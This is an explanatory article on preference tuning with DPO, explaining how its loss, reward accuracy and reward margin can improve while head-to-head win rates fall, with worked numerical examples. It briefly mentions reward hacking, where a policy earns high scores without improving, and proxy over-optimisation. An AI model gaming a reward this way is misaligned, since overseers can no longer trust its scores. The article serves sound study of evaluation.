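# Why preference-tuned language models can score better in training and worse in head-to-head comparisons

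## Preference tuning, its training metrics and the head-to-head test

Preference tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to produce text and follow instructions. It uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label on the answer that somebody preferred. Developers rely on comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one themselves.

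A developer can check whether the tuning worked in two ways. During training, the software reports a few metrics computed from the stored comparisons. At intervals during training or at the end, the model also writes new answers, and a judge (usually another language model) compares each one with a baseline answer. In many runs, the two checks disagree.

Training a raw model and evaluating it takes five steps: supervised fine-tuning, collecting preference pairs, preference tuning, generating new answers, and judging them.

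### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Because this product is tiny, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of −120 for an answer of 100 tokens averages −1.2 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3.

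In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good example answers. Preference tuning then trains the resulting SFT model further. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model, which the software uses to measure how far training has moved the policy.

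The next step is to collect preference pairs. In the standard recipe, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick one. Each pair consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In practice, the answers don't always come from the SFT model being trained. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs from a different, similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, with answers from a large language model that they could not identify. Such answers are called off-policy data because another model, or an earlier state of the same one, produced them. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in its current state.

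Preference labels also usually don't show how much raters agreed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict. A pair on which raters split almost evenly can therefore have the same label as one on which they all agreed.

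### The Bradley-Terry model and the older route

To turn such labels into a training signal, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two answers with the chance that a rater picks the first. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

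where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half; a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards counts. This is a real assumption about people, and a fairly strong one. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778, an example that Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give while warning that actual preferences need not comply.

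Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to tune a model on preference pairs, has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that its scores predict the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. Then the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy itself produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favours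 answers that the reference model makes improbable. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate text throughout training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also criticises it for instability and for reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without being any better.

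### The DPO loss

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses preference data to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the preference data to train the policy directly. An algebraic derivation makes this possible.

For any reward function, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

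π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to use in practice. But solve the equation for the reward and one gets

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What is left contains the policy, the reference model and beta, and nothing else. The loss for one pair is

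−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The first minus the second is the reward margin. DPO thus trains a classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, with the margin as its score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* correctly calls the tuned model a by-product of training a reward model. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) still starts from the same implicit reward and loss.

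Beta sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model, so a higher beta means the policy moves less. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another three to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the answers is then log 3, about 1.1. To produce that difference, the policy has to shift the log-probability ratio of the two answers by 11 if beta is 0.1, but only by 2.2 if beta is 0.5. The loss contains no KL divergence term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, working only through the reference model in the ratios.

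The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. It weights each pair by σ(−margin), so pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly get the strongest push. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) groups DPO with other methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and writes each method's loss as a function of the reward margin. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO's loss is the squared distance between the margin and 1, so it rises again once the margin passes 1. SLiC's loss is zero for any margin of 1 or more.

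### One pair worked through

Take a single pair, a beta of 0.1, and a policy some way into its training.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −115 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −130 | −128 |
| Difference (policy minus reference) | −10 | −13 |
| Implicit reward (difference times 0.1) | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The reward margin is −1.0 − (−1.3) = 0.3. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.574 that a rater would pick the chosen answer, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model were identical, so both rewards were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693. The loss has fallen, and this pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.43.

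The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct. But the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability than the chosen one (−128 against −130), and the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less probable than it was before training.

Changing beta also changes the margin and the loss, even if the policy stays the same. With a beta of 0.5, the same eight-token or eight-hundred-token answers, with the same log-probabilities, would have a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201.

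### What the training software logs

Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs with a positive reward margin. It appears in the log of practically every DPO run, next to the loss and the average margin. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source implementation in the TRL library, lists what the software records by default:

- the average loss
- the average log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answers
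- the average implicit reward of each
- the average reward margin
- the reward accuracy

The list also includes general quantities, such as the learning rate and the entropy of the model's token predictions. It doesn't include the KL divergence from the reference model or any comparison of newly written answers. Beta defaults to 0.1, and the reference model defaults to the policy before training.

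Thinking Machines' training library logs much the same metrics: loss, accuracy, margin, chosen reward and rejected reward. Its documentation defines the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards, but in its sample log the two rewards differ by 0.0215 while the margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that, as if the code had multiplied by a beta of 0.1 twice. One sample log is limited evidence, but it is a reason to check how a library computes its margin before comparing it with another library's.

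TRL can log win rates during training, but does not do so by default. Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback* documents an experimental add-on that, at each evaluation step, generates answers to the evaluation prompts, has a judge compare them with the reference model's, and logs the result. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* describes the library's standard add-ons. One of them saves newly generated answers for a person to read, but none computes a win rate. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore sees metric curves but no text written by the model.

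### The win rate

In the head-to-head test, the model generates an answer to each prompt in a set. It samples one token at a time from its probability distribution, appending each token before sampling the next. The temperature setting controls how random this sampling is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. A baseline supplies a second answer to the same prompt, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer, with ties counting half. For example, 90 wins, 20 ties and 90 losses on 200 prompts give a win rate of 50 per cent.

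Zhang and Ranganath write the underlying quantity as an average taken three times over:

win rate = average over prompts x, over answers y from the model, and over answers y′ from the baseline, of P(y preferred to y′ | x).

A win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline and the judge, and it means little unless all three are reported. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 tests, with GPT-4 as judge and human-written summaries as the baseline, a DPO model won about 61 per cent of the time on Reddit posts, the kind of text it had trained on, and a PPO model won 57 per cent. On news articles, against that dataset's reference summaries, the same DPO model won 36 per cent of the time and the PPO model 26 per cent. DPO stayed ahead of PPO in both tests, but both models' win rates were much lower on the news articles.

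The choice of judge matters as well, since LLM judges have biases of their own.

### Stored answers and written answers

The training metrics and the win rate are measured on different text. To compute a loss or a margin, the software feeds a stored answer through the model and records the probability of each token given the stored tokens before it, even where the model would have generated a different token. This method, called teacher forcing, is fast because the model does not have to generate any text. The win rate compares answers from free generation, where each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the tokens after it.

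Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate the point with two stored answers on how solar panels work. Both begin "PV cells". The chosen answer says that the cells absorb sunlight, and the rejected one says that they discharge a mystical energy absorbed from moonbeams. Under teacher forcing, the model is scored on "moonbeams" after text that already mentions the mystical energy, which it might never write by itself. When the model writes its own answer, the third word determines nearly everything that follows. An early mistake stays in the context and can spoil the rest of the answer, a problem called exposure bias.

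Chen and colleagues call the win rate an on-policy metric and ranking accuracy an off-policy one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Reward accuracy is also off-policy, even when it is measured on pairs held back from training, because the software still scores answers that were stored beforehand, though they are new to the model.

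Zhang and Ranganath make the strongest claim for the win rate. They require an evaluation to follow the preferences, so that a model that always gives the worse answer cannot score well, and to weight each answer by how often the model produces it. They prove that only the win rate meets both requirements, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. Reward accuracy fails the second because it may count pairs of answers that the model would rarely write. The proof takes the preferences as given, but in practice they come from a judge, and the proof does not show that any particular judge is trustworthy.

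### The puzzle

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed that their DPO model's dialogue win rate dropped slightly late in training. They asked whether this was over-optimisation, in which a proxy keeps improving after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. A 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues investigated this using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, small by present standards, which summarised Reddit posts for GPT-4 to judge. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and disappeared when they compared models of the same size. Training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

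The puzzle involves two checkpoints, or saved states of the model, from a single training run. The later checkpoint has a lower average loss on the preference pairs, higher reward accuracy and a wider average reward margin. But when both checkpoints answer the same prompts at the same temperature, and the same judge compares their answers with those of the same baseline, the later checkpoint has the lower win rate.

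## Why a lower training loss does not guarantee a higher win rate

A change to the policy can lower DPO's loss and also lower the win rate, so a falling training loss does not guarantee that the model's answers are getting better. A simple calculation with three possible answers is enough to prove this, and Zhang and Ranganath (ICML 2025) give the general argument.

### Two conditions on an evaluation

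Zhang and Ranganath start from prompts, pairs of answers and the probability that raters prefer the first answer in each pair, with no other information about quality. They use this setup to precisely define their two requirements for an evaluation.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, in which each model has only one answer to give. The score should then rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer to its competitor's. In symbols, with y for the model's answer and y′ for the competitor's,

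score(y, y′) = h(P(y preferred to y′ | x)),

where h is any function that always increases.

Prevalence-consistency extends this to models that can give many different answers, and weights each answer by its probability:

score(π, π′) = Σ π(y|x) · π′(y′|x) · score(y, y′),

with the sum running over every possible pair of answers.

Substituting the first formula into the second and averaging over prompts gives the win rate, except that the preference probability is now rescaled by h, the function the theorem allows. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

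If p is the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′, then under the Bradley-Terry model the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference in reward, r(y) − r(y′). The average reward that RLHF maximises is therefore also a form of win rate, one that averages log odds instead of probabilities. The two forms can rank models differently. Suppose every answer from one model beats the baseline with probability 0.6, while half of another model's answers win with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.15. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 60 per cent against 57, but the second has the higher average log odds, 1.43 against 0.41. So the average reward can rise during an RLHF run while the ordinary win rate falls, even if the reward model is perfect.

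### Win rate-correspondence

An objective has win rate-correspondence if improving the objective improves the win rate, in whichever form one has picked. Methods that maximise a form of win rate directly have this property by construction. RLHF is among them, at least as far as the reward part of its objective goes. (An RLHF policy can also improve its total by drifting back towards the reference model, which reduces the KL penalty.)

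Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why DPO lacks win rate-correspondence, the guarantee that a lower loss means a higher win rate. First, stored pairs do not weight answers by how often the model writes them, as a win rate does. Second, the loss is a log-likelihood that measures how well the policy's implicit rewards predict the labels. This differs from a win rate even when the pairs are freshly sampled.

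### Three answers and one stored pair

A small example shows the problem with stored pairs. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The judge always prefers A to B and both to C. The dataset contains one pair, with A chosen and B rejected, and beta is 1.

After training, the policy might give the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. Its implicit reward is then log(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for A and log(0.05 / 0.4) = −2.08 for B. The reward margin is therefore 1.57, and the loss is −log σ(1.57) = 0.189, down from 0.693 at the start.

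The win rate against the reference model comes from going through the answers one at a time. When the policy writes A, it beats B and C and ties with A, which is worth 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. B beats C and ties with B, for 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.3. C can only tie with C, for 0.05. Weighting these by the policy's own probabilities gives

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.27.

The win rate has fallen to about 27 per cent, from the 50 per cent that the reference model scores against itself. A different choice of h would not help, because the new policy wins less often and loses more often than the reference model would.

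The problem is that the loss in this case, log(1 + 1.25 × π(B)/π(A)), does not include π(C). Any policy that makes A six times as probable as B therefore has the same loss, however much probability it gives C.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Probability moves from B to A | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.189 | 62% |
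| Probability moves from A and B to C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.189 | 27% |

A loss of 0.189 is compatible with any win rate between about 5 and 69 per cent. KL divergence distinguishes the two tuned policies in the table, at about 0.19 for the good one and 0.96 for the bad one, but the loss does not include it, so a developer has to measure it separately.

One might object that nobody trains on a single pair. True, but a real dataset usually has only one pair or a handful for each prompt, and the number of possible answers to a prompt is astronomical. Nearly all of them are in C's position. What protects them in practice is that training starts from a sensible model, changes it in small steps and carries lessons over from one prompt to another. That protection may be quite good. It comes from the network and the training procedure, though, and nothing in the loss enforces it. (Why training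 would push probability towards answers like C in the first place is a separate matter, to do with how the gradient acts on similar answers.)

### Fresh pairs and the logarithm

Even if a developer fixes the problem by having the policy generate new pairs throughout training, the loss still doesn't measure win rate, as an example with only two answers can show.

In a simple example, a model can give only two answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, beta is 1, and raters prefer A to B three times out of four. Every pair of different answers compares A with B, so it doesn't matter whether the pairs are stored or freshly generated. A policy that writes A 95 per cent of the time has an average loss of 0.787, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model, but its win rate against the reference model is 61 per cent. A policy that writes A 75 per cent of the time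 has the lowest possible loss, 0.562, but a lower win rate of 56 per cent.

Training loss and win rate can diverge because the loss is logarithmic. Win rate rises by the same amount for every percentage point of probability that moves from response B to response A, whereas log-likelihood is highest when the predicted preference matches the raters' actual split. If raters favour A three to one, the best prediction is 75 per cent. A policy whose margin implies 95 per cent has a higher loss overall because it incurs a large loss on the quarter of pairs where the raters chose B.

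A reasonable defence of DPO is that it gives up some win rate to keep the policy close to the reference model, as intended. The KL penalty in RLHF exists to stop the policy from writing A 95 per cent of the time, and in this example RLHF would produce the same policy that minimises the DPO loss.

### Sharing an optimum with RLHF

DPO's loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimum, but a training curve measures the loss of the imperfect policies that come before it. The two objectives can rank those policies differently, so a lower DPO loss during training does not guarantee a better policy under the RLHF objective.

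In this example, the data has no gaps, and all three pairs occur equally often. The reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, the judge still ranks them in the order A, B, C, and beta is 1. The DPO loss and the win rate now both approach their best values as the policy puts nearly all its probability on A and gives B far more of the remainder than C. We can compare two policies that have not reached that point.

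| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.494 | 66.7% | 0.30 |
| Later policy | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.316 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

The later policy has a much lower loss and a lower win rate. It has also moved further from the reference model, so staying close to that model can't explain the lower win rate here. The earlier policy's loss comes mostly from ranking C above B, a mistake that the logarithm penalises heavily even though the policy writes A 70 per cent of the time. The later policy corrects this mistake but writes the second-best answer more often than the best.

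The fall in win rate is modest, and both policies comfortably beat the reference model. But in practice every comparison is between imperfect policies, because no one trains a language model to the exact minimum of its loss.

The shared optimum also depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. One is that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. Minimising the DPO loss then finds the implicit rewards that best fit the labels among those the model can express, and which rewards fit best depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

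They prove that the result can be worse than no training. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable number, θ, which makes the answers' probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer lowers that of the second, which is the best. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives all three the same probability. If the dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to fit them. With only those comparisons and a beta of 10, the loss reaches its minimum at θ = 0.1, where the best answer's probability has dropped from 33 to 30 per cent and the average true reward from 1 to about 0.97. This happens even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

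Gopalan and colleagues say that RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way. Their analysis covers policies that stay close to the reference model, and a policy with one parameter is far simpler than a network with billions. Still, it shows that even minimising the loss does not guarantee improvement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It shows that the policy minimising the DPO loss reweights the reference model by the ratio of the distribution of chosen answers to that of rejected answers. DPO and RLHF may therefore converge to very different policies, depending on who wrote the answers in the dataset.

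### What Zhang and Ranganath measured

If DPO's loss is a poor guide to win rate because it measures something else, the loss of a method that optimises win rate should be a better guide. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with the open model Pythia-2.8B on two preference datasets. They decided the comparisons with an oracle judge, a model whose verdicts they treated as the true preferences.

Across the runs that optimised win rate directly, training loss did track the win rate on test prompts. Ranking the runs by loss and by win rate gave similar orders, with a p-value of 8.27 × 10⁻⁵ for the Spearman rank correlation. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, a match that close would turn up about once in 12,000 tries. (The p-value says how surprising the match is. It does not say how strong the correlation is.)

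The result fits the theory, but the calculation leaves out the DPO runs, so it can't show that DPO's loss tracks win rate any less closely. The evidence for that comes from other researchers, who measured weak correlations in DPO runs. The test set had only 100 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the oracle judge was only 68.8 per cent accurate.

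The methods with the better-behaved loss were also hard to optimise, and they performed worse in practice than in theory. How well a run was optimised predicted its performance better than the choice of objective did. I think this is the most useful finding for anyone considering abandoning DPO because of the argument above.

 A loss can be a good thing to train on and a bad thing to judge progress by.

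### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem takes the preferences as given, so it is no reason to trust a win rate from a bad judge over a loss computed on careful human labels. The problem with the loss is that it can fall without the win rate rising, even when both use the same preferences.

Win rate is the "only evaluation" only in the sense that no other score respects preference data, and developers often have information that preference data lacks. For example, if a prompt asks for the solution to an equation, they can check the solution. Requiring prevalence-consistency is also a substantive choice, because it makes every score an average. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, that can lower its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but a developer may reasonably care about it far more than that. An average over single answers also can't capture how varied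 a model's answers are.

### Reading progress off the loss

Some researchers report measures on stored pairs because these are repeatable. *MixDPO* (2026) reports win rates against the SFT model alongside the average difference in log-probability between the preferred and the other answer in human-labelled pairs. It argues that win rates vary with the sampling of answers and with the LLM judge, whereas the log-probability difference comes out the same every time. That is a real advantage, but it is right to report both measures, because the log-probability difference is measured on stored text and, as the three-answer example shows, can improve while the answers the model writes get worse.

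In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) treat a lower DPO loss as a sign of better performance. They propose a new way to label pairs of answers. A judge describes in a sentence or two what each answer lacks, software measures how similar in meaning the description and the answer are, and the answer with the higher similarity becomes the chosen one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with online DPO, in which the model writes the pairs itself during training, and compared their labels with ordinary 1-to-10 ratings and with a random judge. The judge was the same model, either frozen in its original state or updated as it trained.

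| Source of the labels | Change in DPO loss | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Random judge | −0.0011 | 49.9% |
| 1-to-10 ratings | −0.0020 | 50.1% |
| Missing-content ratings, changing judge | −0.0033 | 51.3% |
| Missing-content ratings, frozen judge | −0.0059 | 52.0% |

Stranges and Yang stress that their best method reduced the loss 2.95 times as much as numerical ratings did, but all the reductions are tiny. DPO's loss starts at 0.693, and even the largest reduction is less than 1 per cent of that, about what a margin of 0.012 on every pair would produce. The random judge's loss also fell, by 0.0011, which is more than half the fall with numerical ratings. Random labels on newly written pairs contain nothing to learn, so the expected loss can only stay at 0.693 or rise. The random judge's result is therefore a fair indication of how much these losses vary by chance.

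The losses are also not directly comparable, because each run computed its loss on its own labels. A labelling rule that is easier to predict will produce a lower loss, whether or not it picks better answers.

Stranges and Yang also had GPT-4o mini judge 1,000 written answers for each model. Models with larger falls in loss had higher win rates, as one would expect if the loss were informative. But with 1,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so none of the four models is distinguishable from the original. Stranges and Yang acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant, yet they conclude that better training outcomes "measurably increased win rates". They also found no difference between any of the tuned models and the original on four standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

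## What reward accuracy and reward margin measure

Besides the loss, developers can track reward accuracy and reward margin, which both measure change relative to the reference model. A reward accuracy of 90 per cent therefore does not mean that the model prefers the better answer nine times out of ten. A policy can do well on both measures while still giving most rejected answers a higher probability than the chosen ones.

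### Moving in the right direction and getting there

A pair counts towards reward accuracy if the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's is higher than under the reference model. It counts towards ranking accuracy if the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one. A pair can therefore count towards reward accuracy while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's.

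They also work out exactly how far a pair has to move. Let c be the log of the reference model's probability for the rejected answer divided by its probability for the chosen one, so that c is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Rearranging the definition of the reward margin gives

reward margin = β × ( log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] + c ).

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm inside the brackets is at least zero, which means that the margin has to reach βc. Since DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(margin), the same condition holds for the loss:

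the ranking is correct if and only if loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

This is their Theorem 4.1. In the single pair worked through earlier, c is 5 (−115 minus −120). With a beta of 0.1, the margin has to reach 0.5, and the loss has to fall to 0.474, before the policy stops favouring the rejected answer. The margin had reached only 0.3 and the loss had fallen only to 0.554, so the policy still favoured the rejected answer, even though the pair counted as correct because its margin was positive.

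The threshold moves quickly with c. These are the values for a beta of 0.1:

| c (reference model's lead for the rejected answer) | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

A log-probability difference of 20 or 50 is not unusual for answers of a few hundred tokens. To flip a pair with a c of 50, the policy needs implicit rewards that put the probability of a rater picking the chosen answer above 99%. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a moderate error in the reference model can, in practice, prevent DPO from learning the correct ranking.

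The first row of the table shows the opposite case. The reference model already favours the chosen answer by 20, and the policy favours it by less, so the reward margin is −1. The pair counts as incorrect under reward accuracy, even though the policy still ranks the chosen answer higher.

### How seldom training changes a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of several open models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. They tested the models on up to 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets. Most of the tuned models ranked fewer than 60 per cent of the examples correctly.

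Low ranking accuracy does not always mean that training failed, because DPO ties the policy to the reference model and even a perfectly trained policy would rank some pairs wrongly. When raters prefer one response three to one, the shift of 11 calculated earlier for a beta of 0.1 corrects a c of 5 but not a c of 20. Chen and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would reach on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how the raters split. The median across a range of betas was between 93 and 99 per cent for the four models they examined, but the models' actual ranking accuracies were 40 to 42 per cent.

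The ideal figures are somewhat too high, because a few raters can easily be unanimous about a pair that a larger group would split on. The formula gives an infinite shift when every rater agreed, so Chen and colleagues replaced the unanimous vote with one just short of unanimous. Answer length also makes the actual figures misleadingly low, because chosen answers tend to be longer and each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raises the models' accuracy to 53 or 54 per cent. With that change, the ideal drops to 73 per cent for Gemma and stays near 97 for the others, so a gap of at least 19 points remains.

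To see where the gap comes from, the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They sorted the pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the policy did so as training progressed. The loss fell steadily. But at the step where the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, where a careful developer would stop, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the policy had begun to overfit.

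Results on a legal dataset were very different. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares the open model Ministral-8B before and after DPO on two test sets from the same domain as the training data. Ranking accuracy, which the paper calls reward accuracy, rose from 56.8 to 72.7 per cent on the first and from 56.4 to 91.7 per cent on the second. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, with the same training budget, raised it to only 60.3 and 58.3 per cent. Repeating the DPO run with different random seeds hardly changed the result on the first test set. DPO can therefore correct many rankings, including those of answers the model has not trained on.

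The difference may come from the data. Many of the legal dataset's rejected answers seem to share faults, such as claims without a source or a stock refusal, and a model can learn to give a lower score to any answer with one of these faults. Pairs of ordinary chat replies have less in common with one another. Chen and colleagues trained on only one dataset, so their figure of 10 per cent may not hold for others.

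### Where the margin grows

The reward margin can rise even when few rankings change. In the runs that Chen and colleagues followed, most of the increase came from pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

The gradient explains why training doesn't concentrate on the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. A pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−margin), depends only on how far training has moved the pair from the reference model. At the first step, the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whether the reference model ranks it correctly or is badly wrong about it. A wrongly ranked pair's weight falls below 0.5 as soon as its margin turns positive, well before its ranking flips. An easy pair's weight also shrinks but never reaches zero. It is still about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the margin keeps growing.

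The average margin and average loss can both improve while reward accuracy falls. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset start with a margin of 1 and the other half with 0.2. Further training takes the first half to 3 and the second half to −0.2. The average margin rises from 0.6 to 1.4 and the average loss falls from 0.456 to 0.423, but reward accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent. This is a reason to plot the distribution of margins, or at least accuracy next to the average.

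A wide margin on a particular pair is also weak evidence that the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored every answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary DPO and compared its margins on test pairs with the differences between the two answers' scores. The correlation was 0.29, so differences in scored quality account for less than a tenth of the variation in the margins.

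### Comparing margins and losses between runs

Developers often try several values of beta and compare the curves. Margins and losses aren't comparable across different values of beta, because beta multiplies the margin. In the one-pair example, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.201 without changing the policy. The loss that Theorem 4.1 requires for a correct ranking also drops, to 0.079, and the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

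Dividing the margin by beta removes the problem. The result, 3 in both cases, is the change in the log-probability ratio of the two answers. Reward accuracy needs no correction because it depends only on the sign of the margin. (Two runs with different betas will of course usually produce different policies, and then the accuracies differ for a real reason.)

Losses from different methods are on different scales altogether. For the same margin, the loss functions introduced earlier give:

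| Reward margin | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 4 | 0 |

Margins of 3 give a DPO run an excellent loss but mean that an IPO run has overshot its target. The scale of that target may also differ between papers on IPO. In the version above, the log-probability ratio should shift by 1/β, which is 10 for a beta of 0.1. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a target of β/2, which is 0.05 for the same beta. The paper also describes a larger beta as a stronger tie to the reference model, which doesn't fit the printed formula, so the formula may be a misprint.

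Methods without a reference model change the meaning of the margin as well as its scale. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by SimPO's own beta, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set amount. Suppose both answers in the one-pair example are 100 tokens long. The policy's averages are −1.30 for the chosen answer and −1.28 for the rejected one, so SimPO's margin is negative and the pair counts as wrong, even though DPO's margin for the same policy and pair is positive. Accuracy in a SimPO log is therefore a length-adjusted ranking accuracy. It will often start near 50 per cent and rise slowly, which doesn't mean that SimPO is learning less than DPO.

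ORPO also has no reference model, and it adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. Its total loss can therefore fall because the model is learning to imitate the chosen answers, even if how it ranks them against the rejected ones doesn't change.

### Classifying answers and writing them

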